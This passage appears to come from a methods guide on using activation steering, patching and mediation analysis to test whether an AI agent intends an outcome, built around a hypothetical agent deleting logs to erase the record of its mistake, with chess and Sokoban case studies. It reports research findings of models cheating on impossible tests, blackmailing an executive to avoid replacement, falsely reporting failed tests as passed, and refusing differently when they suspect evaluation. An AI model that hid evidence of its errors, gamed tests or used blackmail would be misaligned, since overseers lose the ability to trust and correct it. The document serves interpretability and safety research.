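Steering starts with two sets of episodes, one in which the agent should expect the record to disappear and one in which it should expect the record to survive. The experimenter averages the activations at the same layer and token in each set, subtracts one average from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference during the test:

direction = average when erased − average when surviving

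edited activation = original activation + m × direction

The number m is the steering strength. At m = −1, the average "erased" activation becomes the average "surviving" activation. The direction includes every average difference between the two sets, so both sets need the same mix of agents that delete the logs and agents that delete the cache. Otherwise, the direction will also include the difference between those two decisions.

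In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured how behaviour depends on steering strength. They built steering directions for personas such as narcissism and psychopathy, then asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various things. Each unit of strength added roughly the same amount to the log-odds of the persona's answer, up to a strength of about 3 in either direction for three personas and 1.5 for two others. Beyond that, the pattern broke down. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers.

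If the log agent followed the same rule and each unit of strength shifted the log-odds by 0.9, steering at m = −2 would lower the probability of deleting the logs from 80 to 40 percent. An agent that started at 99 percent would still delete them 94 percent of the time. The same strength can therefore appear to have a large effect in one episode and a negligible one in another, and a very high strength may break the model. Reporting results for a range of strengths shows whether the choice changes steadily before the model breaks down. It also prevents the experimenter from picking only a strength that gives the expected result.

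The experimenter should choose the range of strengths by its effect on the prediction, for example by asking the model in separate runs whether the record will survive, and should fix the range before looking at any of the model's choices. Positive strengths are also useful. A model that is already certain the record will disappear can't become more certain, so if increasing the strength keeps making the deletion more likely, the direction probably contains something besides the prediction, such as a general readiness to delete files.

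Any large enough push can change what a model does, as Cox and colleagues showed with random pushes. The experimenter therefore needs to compare the chosen direction with many random directions of the same length. Thavarasa and Sukumar found that patching along a learned direction for the truth of the condition gave a transfer score of 0.67, compared with 0.03 for a random direction of the same length.

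Random directions are fairly easy to beat, because most of them have little to do with anything the model uses. A harder comparison is a direction built the same way for a prediction that shouldn't matter, such as whether the folder's date will change. Trying the direction on other material also helps. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained an edit that swapped "dog" and "cat" perfectly on new examples, but it changed at most 1.3 percent of answers when the words were "fox" and "owl". An edit for the loss of a record should also work on the emails and database tables suggested for testing the probe.

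### What the two methods establish

A patch inserts activations that the model actually produced, but it copies every difference between the two runs at that location. Steering is more selective and works on many episodes, but it relies on an average that may not fit any of them well.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) tests a method between patching and steering that copies only the donor's position along a probe's direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The paper compares this selective patch with full patching on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.2-3B. In one arrangement, the selective patch closed 75 percent of the gap and the full patch only 18 percent, perhaps because the full patch also copied content that conflicted with the rest of the prompt. In another, the full patch closed the whole gap and the selective patch had no effect.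 An experimenter should therefore try both patches before concluding that a prediction doesn't matter.

Patching and steering can each remove a prediction or add one. Removing "the record will be erased" from an episode in which the agent deletes the logs tests whether the prediction was necessary for that choice. Adding it to an episode in which the agent deletes the cache tests whether the prediction is sufficient to make the agent delete the logs instead.

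Heimersheim and Nanda show why the two tests can disagree. Suppose the network has two copies of the prediction, and either is enough to make the agent delete the logs. Removing one copy changes nothing, but adding one causes the deletion. If instead the agent deletes the logs only when it expects this to both erase the record and free enough space, removing either prediction stops the deletion, but adding one without the other doesn't cause it. An intended outcome only has to be part of the reason for an action, so the agent can intend to erase the record even if predicting that outcome isn't enough to make it act. Removing the prediction is therefore the more direct test, and adding it can detect an effect that removal misses because of a second copy.

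The two-copy problem occurs in practice. He and Wu trained two models with a spare route between their modules. When the main route was switched off, the models gave only 22 and 6 fewer correct answers out of 512, which alone would suggest that they hardly used it. But replacing the message on that route with a donor's changed 76 and 134 answers to the one that combined the donor's message with the model's own memory. Other parts of a network can also take over when an experimenter disables one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the other parts made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

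An effect from removing activations doesn't show what they represented. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) examines a language model's choices involving pain and pleasure. Removing the activation at one layer lowered the model's preference for one option over another from 1.25 to 1.125 in log-odds. Replacing it with the average activation for pain or for pleasure left the preference at 1.25. The layer seems to have contributed to the preference, but there is no sign that it did so by distinguishing pain from pleasure. All these values are multiples of an eighth, so rounding may have hidden a smaller effect.

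Choosing how many layers and tokens to edit involves a trade-off. An edit to one layer and token is the easiest to interpret, but it will miss copies of the prediction elsewhere. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, for instance, edits to activations during an agent's reasoning gave limited control over its moves in a grid world. A wider edit reaches more copies but is also more likely to overwrite the agent's decision. Replacing every activation from the backup sentence onwards would rerun the donor, so the score would be 1 whatever the agent intended.

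Wider edits don't always have larger effects. When Thavarasa and Sukumar patched every attention head in a band of layers in Gemma-3-12B, the transfer score was only 0.09, compared with 0.58 for ten selected heads. Zhang and Nanda, however, found that patching several neighbouring layers together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. The experimenter should report how the score changes as the edit grows, and give the most weight to the smallest edit that works.

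### Activations the model never produces

An edit can also create a state that the model would never reach on any real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with activations of just two numbers that always lie within a circle of radius r. Taking the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), both on the circle's edge, gives (r, r), which is outside the circle at about 1.41r from the centre. They also found that three common methods, including adding a difference of averages, produced activations outside the normal range in real language models. Copying a whole activation from a real donor avoids this at the edited position, though the copied activation may still combine unnaturally with the recipient's other activations.

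Some of these departures are harmless because they have no effect on later layers, but others produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network that sorts inputs into two classes, then steered inputs from the second class towards the first using the difference between the class averages. The network reclassified both test inputs, but for one of them the change came entirely from a unit that no normal input of either class had activated. If steering made the log agent switch to the cache in this way, the experimenter would learn nothing about why it normally chooses the logs. An edit that seems harmless in one context can also change the behaviour in another, so the experimenter should test it on varied episodes.

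To detect the problem, an experimenter can compare how far the edited activations lie from natural ones with how far natural activations lie from each other. The experimenter can also check whether the edit activates units that are normally inactive, or move the edited activation back to the nearest point in the normal range and see whether the effect remains. In the tiny network, the effect disappeared after this last step.

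Grant and colleagues also reduced the problem by adding a penalty while the method learns which part of the activations to edit. The penalty applies to edits that land far from the average natural activation with the intended values. In the log case, that average would come from real episodes in which the logs have a backup and everything else matches. With a small penalty, edits to a 7-billion-parameter language model stayed closer to the normal range and were just as accurate. In a simpler artificial task, training on this penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Grant and colleagues warn that keeping edits closer makes abnormal routes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

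### When a model resists the edit

A model may also undo the effect of steering while it is writing. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining probability while steered towards body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying. Then, with the steering still active, it wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

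Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of responses, compared with less than 1 percent for the four smaller models. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. Telling the model to stop when it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of steered responses with a restart from 7.4 to 31.7 percent. These figures include only corrections that the model put into words, so they may miss silent ones.

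Much of this resistance seems to come from the model reading its own text. When the team gave the same model an off-topic opening without steering, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, more often than under steering. But the text may not explain all of the resistance, because the steered model stayed on topic better after its own correction (averaging 54.5 out of 100) than after an on-topic passage of the same length (30.4). The wording of the correction may have been more helpful, or some internal process may have been counteracting the steering.

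The log agent would have many chances to correct an edit. Suppose steering makes it expect the record to survive, but it then rereads the prompt, writes that the backup doesn't cover the old logs and deletes them after all. An experimenter who looked only at the final command would conclude that the prediction didn't matter, even though the agent had returned to its original prediction before deleting the logs. The experimenter should read the reasoning for such corrections and, just before the command, ask the agent again whether the record will survive. If the original prediction has returned, the edit has failed and the run isn't evidence that the erasure was a side effect.

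## Checking that the change acted through the prediction

Suppose an edit makes the log agent delete the cache instead, and a manipulation check shows that it now expects the record to survive. The edit may still have changed the choice in some way other than by changing this prediction. In case B, the agent only wants free space, and it deletes the logs because they score 9 and the cache scores 8. If the edit also makes deleting logs seem riskier, adding 2 to the penalty, the logs score 7 and the agent switches to the cache. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that this agent had wanted to erase the record.

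An edit can also change how much the agent cares about the outcome. The agent in case A switches to the cache if the value it puts on losing the record drops from 3 to below 1, even if it still expects the record to disappear. The switch would still be evidence of intention, unless the edit made the agent more cautious or honest in general.

Steering vectors can easily have such side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tests vectors for traits, such as openness, that have no obvious connection to refusing harmful requests. Steering with these vectors can still change how often attempts to get around a model's refusals succeed, because they overlap with a direction that promotes refusal. Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish between finding a way to control a behaviour and finding a variable that the model itself uses to produce it.

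### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applies it to language models, using definitions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The paper measures how much of the effect of changing gender in a prompt passes through a given component of the model.

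In the log case, the mediator is the agent's internal representation of what will happen to the record. Let Y(e, m) be the probability that the agent deletes the logs, where e is 1 with the edit and 0 without it, and m is the value of that representation. M₀ is its value in the unedited run and M₁ its value in the edited run. Then

total effect = Y(1, M₁) − Y(0, M₀)

direct effect = Y(1, M₀) − Y(0, M₀)

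indirect effect = Y(0, M₁) − Y(0, M₀).

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter saves the representation from the unedited run, then reruns the model with the edit, overwriting the representation with the saved value. This works if the edit comes earlier in the network than the representation. If the edit acts on the representation itself, the experimenter can remove the part of the edit that lies along the prediction's direction and apply the rest.

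The numbers in this table are invented.

| Edit | Representation of what will happen to the record | Probability of deleting the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 80% |
| On | Free to change | 30% |
| On | Held at its original value | 65% |
| Off | Set to its value from the edited run | 45% |

The edit lowers the probability of deleting the logs by 50 percentage points. When the prediction can't change, the edit still lowers that probability by 15 points, so 15 points of the drop are direct and the other 35 come through the prediction. As a check, the last row shows the effect of changing the prediction without the rest of the edit, which is also 35 points.

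The two estimates differ when the effect of the prediction depends on what else the edit has changed. If the last row had been 40 percent, for example, the indirect effect would have been 40 points, and the direct and indirect effects would have added up to 55 instead of 50. The direct effect's share of the total also depends on the scale. In the table, it is 30 percent in probabilities and 34 percent in log-odds. An experimenter should therefore report the results of all four runs as well as a single percentage.

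### What the split assumes

The calculation assumes that the experimenter has held every copy of the prediction fixed. If the edit changes a copy that the experimenter didn't hold fixed, that copy's effect will count as direct even though it passed through a prediction. The opposite error occurs if the held activations also carry the decision or a general reluctance to delete files. Holding them then also blocks effects that don't pass through the prediction, and the experimenter will wrongly attribute those effects to it.

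When the agent reasons in writing, the edit can change its words, and the saved run then has no matching values for the new tokens. The method is easiest to apply to the agent's preference at the end of the prompt for this reason. Combining a saved representation with an edited run can also produce activations outside the normal range.

An edit may act through several mediators, which may influence one another. It might change what the agent expects to happen to the record, how much space it expects to free and how risky deletion seems. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses a form of mediation analysis that estimates the effect through each mediator without assuming a causal order among them. In that paper's network, the direct effect is zero by design because all information must pass through the listed concepts. A language model's residual stream has no such bottleneck,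 so an experimenter can't assume that a list of mediators is complete.

Some experiments measure the mediator without setting it, which requires stronger assumptions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. The model declined up to 66.5 percent of the questions when they steered it towards low confidence, and as few as 7 percent when they steered it towards high confidence. Using regression, they attributed 67 percent of the effect to a change in the model's confidence and 26 percent to a second mediator, a change in its decision rule (a different chance of declining at the same level of confidence).

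An experimenter could make the same distinction for the log agent by plotting its probability of deleting the logs against how strongly it expects the record to disappear. An edit that changes only the prediction moves the agent along this curve, while one that changes how much the agent cares about the record, or how willing it is to delete anything, shifts the curve.

However, the 67 percent figure is less informative than it looks. The estimated direct effect was 39 percent of the total, so the three parts add up to well over 100 percent, which can happen with this kind of regression. The measure of confidence was also very close to a measure of the choice, because it compared the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, and the model gave whichever response was most probable. A mediator like that will seem to account for most of the effect of almost any edit.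 Using the probability of the delete command to measure the log agent's prediction would be the equivalent mistake.

### Evaluation awareness and refusal

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, separated several ways an edit can change a model's actions. They studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Earlier experiments had found that steering a model towards this recognition makes it refuse harmful requests more often. Evaluation awareness is a belief about the present situation rather than a predicted consequence, but it raises the same problem. The steering may increase refusals by changing the belief, or it may increase them directly.

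The team worked mainly with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, which sometimes writes that the user might be testing it. For each neuron in the model's feedforward networks, they compared the activation, a single number, in those sentences with its activation in the rest of the same reasoning. They then held the neurons that differed most at their average activation in the other sentences. Fixing 5,000 of the model's 1.8 million neurons this way nearly eliminated written mentions of a test, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests.

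The edit could have reduced refusal in three ways:

- It removes sentences about testing from the reasoning, and the final answer depends on that reasoning.
- It weakens awareness that the model doesn't put into words.
- It reduces a push towards refusal that comes from the neurons themselves. Each neuron adds its own direction to the residual stream, and some of these directions overlap with the one that separates refusing from complying. Strong overlaps were four to six times as common among the selected neurons as among random neurons from the same layers.

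To isolate the push towards refusal, the team made a second version of the edit. At each layer, they calculated the change Δ that the edit would make to the network's output. They then removed the part of Δ that lay along the refusal direction r and applied the rest:

modified change = Δ − (r · Δ) r,

where r has length 1. The model still hardly ever mentioned tests, but it refused more often than under the full edit.

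They compared the two edits on the same 440 harmful requests, with three runs of each. These are the results with 10,000 neurons:

| Condition | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No edit | 59.7% |
| Full edit | 54.0% |
| Edit that preserves the refusal component | 57.3% |

The full edit lowered refusal by 5.7 points, and preserving the refusal component reversed 57 percent of that drop. The team split the remaining drop by whether the unedited run had mentioned a test. Runs that had mentioned one contributed 4 percent of the total drop, and the others contributed 39 percent. Across edits of different sizes, the refusal component accounted for 48 to 57 percent of the drop. The missing sentences about a test accounted for only 4 to 10 percent, with intervals that included zero.

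The share for missing sentences is small partly because only 108 of the 1,320 unedited runs mentioned a test. But the sentences don't seem to have mattered much even in those runs. With the refusal component preserved, refusal fell by about 2.8 points in runs that had mentioned a test and 2.4 points in runs that hadn't. The first figure is rough because it comes from only 108 runs.

A separate comparison used only questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the edit. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 54.5 percent. The edit could not have lowered refusal on these questions by removing mentions of a test, so it must have acted in some other way.

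The team also held the text fixed by keeping the model's original reasoning up to the end of the first sentence about a test and applying the edit only to what followed. The model refused about 95 percent of these requests without the edit, and refusal fell by at most 2.2 points with it. The change from 56.5 to 46.4 percent is a shift of 0.41 in log-odds, and the same shift from 95 percent would lower refusal by only about 2 points. The small drop is therefore consistent with an equally strong effect that doesn't depend on the text, so it doesn't show that the sentence was important.

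In the example with the logs, the experimenter holds the prediction fixed and lets everything else change. Feng and colleagues did the reverse, letting awareness weaken while preserving the push towards refusal. Their 57 percent is therefore a direct effect in the sense defined earlier only if awareness and that push are separate. If the neurons are active because the model has recognised a test, awareness may lead to refusal through their push. Preserving the push would then block part of the indirect effect.

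The same problem could arise with the log agent. A neuron that represents "the record will be erased" might directly promote the command that deletes the logs, which we would expect if the agent deletes them to erase the record. Keeping that direct effect unchanged would hide the effect the test is meant to find, so it is better to hold the prediction fixed.

The remaining 39 percent is an upper limit on the effect of unwritten awareness, because it includes the effects of anything else the edit changed and possibly some refusal that the team's refusal direction failed to capture. The breakdown covers only one model and one set of requests.

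### Emotion, authorisation and cheating

Some edits change what a model does without any clear sign that it expects a different result. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found such edits in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and used its activations to build a vector for each one. They then used these vectors to steer the model while it worked on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Cheating rose from about 5 percent with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70 percent with strong steering towards it. Cheating fell from about 65 to 10 percent as the strength of the "calm" vector increased.

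In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. Without steering, it cheated in 30 percent of runs, for example with a shortcut that worked only for evenly spaced numbers. With moderate steering towards desperation, it cheated every time, although its text showed no clear sign of desperation. The rate of cheating does not show whether the steered model expected the same result from cheating but cared more about passing, expected less from another honest attempt, or gave less weight to the purpose of the task.

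Stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour. The model played an email assistant that had learned that the executive responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Mild steering towards anger made blackmail more common, but stronger steering made it less common. At the highest strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. An experimenter who counted only blackmail might think the angrier model had become less hostile.

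An independent researcher tried to extend this work to a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, in *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected. In one scenario, steering towards calm and confidence raised cheating from 26 to 44 percent, and steering away from them lowered it to 4 percent. In another, steering towards them lowered cheating from 46 to 8 percent. The researcher also built a direction from stories about AI agents acting with or without authorisation. Where it had the largest effect, subtracting the direction lowered cheating from 65 to 20 percent, and adding it raised cheating to 72 percent.

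A stronger sense of authorisation could plausibly make a model treat a shortcut as permitted without changing the result it expects from using it. These figures are tentative because they come from one small model and the two AI judges that labelled cheating agreed only moderately. Only one judge labelled the authorisation results. The direction also had no effect in a scenario where cheating meant adding a row to a database.

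In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also tracked what the model believed while they steered it. They built a direction from stories about everyday tasks going badly or well, none of which involved cheating. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests and told it not to edit the tests. Without steering, it cheated in 97 percent of runs. The table shows the results as they subtracted more of the direction. The last column covers only runs without cheating.

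| Steering strength | Runs with cheating | Replies to a failed test that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

With the weakest steering shown, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Its belief about the tests therefore doesn't explain why it cheated less. With the strongest steering, in 13 of 20 episodes, the model repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed, so it had no reason to cheat. Steering along the same direction reduced cheating in at least two ways, depending on the strength.

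### Five checks

The first check is an outcome readout, which measures the agent's prediction in every edited run and at every edit strength to check whether the edit changed it. The experimenter shouldn't measure along the direction used for the edit, because adding a direction to the activations raises the score along that direction whether or not the model uses it. Feng and colleagues built their probe for unwritten awareness from a separate dataset and chose their neurons without using it. For the log agent, the readout should also cover predictions that the edit shouldn't change, such as how much space each deletion will free.

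An edit can clearly change the model's action while a readout shows a much less clear change in its belief. As a comparison, Feng and colleagues also steered QwQ-32B away from evaluation awareness with an ordinary vector. On a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, refusal fell from 31.0 to 23.1 percent, but the share of runs that mentioned a test fell only from 14.0 to 11.0 percent, which was not statistically significant.

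Next, the experimenter should test whether the edit damaged unrelated abilities. If the log agent can no longer read a directory listing or restart the job, its choice of directory is little evidence of its aims. Fixing 30,000 neurons in QwQ-32B left its accuracy on mathematics problems at 83.9 percent, compared with 84.0 percent without the edit, but the comparison used only 100 problems and two runs and could have missed a small decline. General tests can also miss a specific failure, such as a model misreading the results of its own work, so some test tasks should resemble the one under study.

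The third check is whether the edit also changes other behaviours that should depend on the same prediction. If the log agent now expects the record to survive, it should have less reason to suggest making a copy first. If someone later asks where to find the record of the mistake, it should point to the file. An edit that only discourages deleting logs would leave these behaviours unchanged. An edit that makes the agent generally cautious would also stop it deleting temporary files unrelated to the record.

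The "desperate" vector increased cheating and blackmail and made the model harsher towards users. A general change of state explains this range of effects more easily than a change in one predicted outcome does. Anthropic also measured several behaviours when it weakened representations related to evaluation awareness in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Cooperation with misuse increased most, while power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

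Fourth, the experimenter should compare the edit with several matched random edits. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the share of a model's outputs in one category by 6.6 and 7.8 points at the two highest strengths, while the chosen direction had much larger effects. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) uses random directions and also a control that changes how the direction is found. For the log agent, an experimenter could build a direction from the same episodes after shuffling the labels for whether the record survived.

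Random edits can also affect the readout. When Feng and colleagues fixed 30,000 random neurons, the probe score for awareness on the prompts alone fell by 1.07, compared with 1.98 for the selected neurons. More than half of the apparent reduction in awareness may therefore have come from disturbing so many neurons. Anthropic built its control vectors from pairs of ordinary sentences whose difference in meaning shouldn't matter, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

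The last check is to edit the agent's prediction of a different outcome. For example, if the experimenter makes the agent in case A expect that deleting the logs will free no space, it should delete both the logs and the cache. If it instead avoids the logs, as it does after the edit about the record, the experimenter can't attribute the effect of the record edit to the agent's prediction about the record.

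Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, had this problem when comparing two explanations of why models behave differently when they believe developers are watching. The models may be scheming to protect their goals, or they may be behaving as researchers seem to want. To measure evaluation awareness, the team told GPT-OSS-20B to write its code in a particular style if it suspected a test. Steering with features related to scheming raised this measure about as much as steering with features related to pleasing researchers. This result doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two sets of features may influence the same process, or almost any steering of that strength may have this effect.

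## Results from networks that play chess and Sokoban

Board games suit these methods well because the rules determine the result of every move, so an experimenter can use them to check any prediction. Researchers have found networks that look several moves ahead in chess and in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. They have changed how the networks play by editing that look-ahead.

Such a result bears on intention only if the edit changed the model's prediction of an outcome, not just its plan. Suppose a chess player is about to sacrifice a knight so that a rook can deliver checkmate next turn. The sacrifice is the next move, the rook move is a planned action, and the checkmate is a predicted outcome. If someone secretly altered the plan, the player's moves would change, but this would show only that the player follows plans. To find out whether the player was sacrificing the knight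 to get checkmate, they would have to alter the player's belief that checkmate will follow. Likewise, if the log agent plans to delete the logs and restart the job, editing that plan would change its commands whether or not it wanted the record gone.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer that takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, so every square has its own activations at each layer.

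The team selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a much weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

Each puzzle served as a recipient and needed a donor position that differed in one small but decisive way. The team found donors automatically:

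1. They generated a few hundred variants of the puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square.
2. They kept the variants in which Leela gave the original best move a probability below 10 percent.
3. They dropped variants that also lowered the weak network's log-odds for that move by more than 0.2, since these usually spoiled the move for an obvious reason. They also dropped variants that made the position much better for the player, which usually created a different winning move.
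4. From the rest, they picked the variant that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

They then patched one square at one layer at a time. In the early layers, the square where the two positions differed had the largest effect, and in the late layers, the destination of the first move (g6 in the example) did. In between, the destination of the player's follow-up move (h4) became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55.

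Leela ranks a different first move highest in every donor position, so the patch might have copied that ranking along with the look-ahead. This is less likely because Leela scores a move using only the final activations at its start and end squares, so the patched information at h4 could affect the knight move's score only if it reached one of those squares. The patch could also have raised the scores of other moves that land on h4, which would lower the knight move's probability without any look-ahead.

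In a second experiment, the team studied an attention head that often passes information from the destination of the follow-up move to the destination of the first move. They set the attention value for that connection to zero, changing one of about 1.5 million such values in the network. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the right move by over 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

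Neither experiment separates the planned rook move from its result, because the activations at h4 might represent "the rook goes to h4", "a rook on h4 gives checkmate" or both. A third experiment comes closer by using attention heads in Leela that match how particular pieces move. "Rook heads", for example, connect squares along ranks and files. When the follow-up was a rook move to h4, the team stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the square where the rook currently stood. Leela could still represent the rook's move, but should no longer have been able to compute what the rook would attack from there. The log-odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

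This edit resembles cutting the link between an action and its outcome. Once the rook move appears to achieve nothing, the knight sacrifice no longer has a purpose, and Leela becomes less likely to play it. However, the edit removed information without substituting a different prediction, and the same heads probably also help Leela process the current position.

Chess puzzles are also poorly suited to telling one aim from another, because each has a single winning move. The experiment can show that Leela's choice depends on what comes later, but not which of several later effects Leela chose the move to bring about. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play either.

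*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Corrupting the squares that belonged to one line often made Leela choose the other. This is weaker evidence of intention than if the log agent found another way to erase its record, because Leela already rated both first moves highly. Anything that lowered one move's rating would tend to leave the other rated highest.

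Cruz also found that the mechanism varies with the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the follow-up lands elsewhere. When the opponent's reply goes to a different square from the first move, patching any single head had little effect. Jenner and colleagues' results come mostly from the first type, since the first two moves land on the same square in 83 percent of their puzzles. An experimenter who used those puzzles to find where Leela looks ahead could edit the same head in another chess position, see no change and wrongly conclude that the network wasn't looking ahead.

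### When the network finds the right move and plays another

A network's look-ahead can find the winning move without determining the move it plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. In some puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the complete network played a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that Leela solved under the same selection rules.

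The team repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe identified the follow-up move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In one position, Leela gave the winning move a probability of 5.8 percent, and cutting the single attention connection lowered this to 1.0 percent. The look-ahead therefore supported the winning move, but not strongly enough for Leela to play it.

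Leela also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move Leela played. The network can therefore identify the better result when given both positions, but this doesn't show that it compared them while choosing a move, because its input at that point was only the position before either move.

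These puzzles show that a prediction can affect a network's preferences without determining what the network does. Checkmate isn't an intended outcome of the move Leela actually plays, even though a probe can find the mating move and editing the look-ahead has a measurable effect. Similarly, the log agent might predict that deleting the logs will erase the record, become more inclined to delete them as a result, and then delete the cache for some stronger reason. An auditor would be right to worry about that inclination, but it wouldn't explain why the agent deleted the cache. Leela's inclination towards the winning move wouldn't appear in a record of its moves alone, but that move became almost six times less likely when the team cut the connection.

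Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrode the look-ahead. In 87.3 percent of forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The team scored the moves favoured at each layer with formulas from Stockfish, another chess program, for features such as king safety and the threats each side faces. The later layers increasingly favoured safer moves. When the team steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions helped much less.

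The steering behind the 71.7 percent figure did more than uncover solutions that the network had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved before. It produced 519 new successes, but it also made Leela fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved. The team built the steering direction by calculating which change in the activations would most alter the safety score of the network's final choice. The edit therefore pushed Leela towards riskier moves by design, and such moves are often the answer in puzzles full of sacrifices. A preference for safety probably contributes to the forgotten puzzles, but the experiment changed the kinds of move the network favours, not its prediction of what would happen.

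To test whether Leela was trained to play safe in such positions, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela learns to imitate. On forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of the search went to the winning move, so training on these positions would have taught Leela to play that move. Their explanation is that Leela learned a habit that works in most games and applied it where it fails.

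*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake by a newer Leela network. White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability to features that give too much weight to defending White's own position. This is one case study, but it used a different method and a different network from Sandmann and colleagues.

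A model that displays its predictions may not rely on them. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained a video model to draw its next chess move, the board after that move, the opponent's reply and so on. The model starts from random noise and cleans up all the frames together over 30 steps. Its next move was correct in 56.4 percent of puzzles when the team read it from the finished video, and in 63.9 percent when they read it after the first step, while several candidate moves still overlapped in the picture. Learning to draw the continuation improved the model's play, according to the paper. But since the move can be read so early, the finished pictures of later boards may have little influence on it and could simply illustrate it.

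### Changing a planned route in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a model of the rules. The network processes each board several times before every step and keeps a separate set of activations for each square.

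The team trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe can also output "never". Across the whole board, the outputs form connected routes that mostly lead boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the team made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, as one would expect if it used the time to plan.

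They then tested whether the agent follows these routes. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To make a square represent a different answer, they added that answer's probe direction to the square's activations. They edited every square on the short route to represent "never" and the start of the long route to represent the direction of travel along it. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

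| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same edit with random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same edit with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

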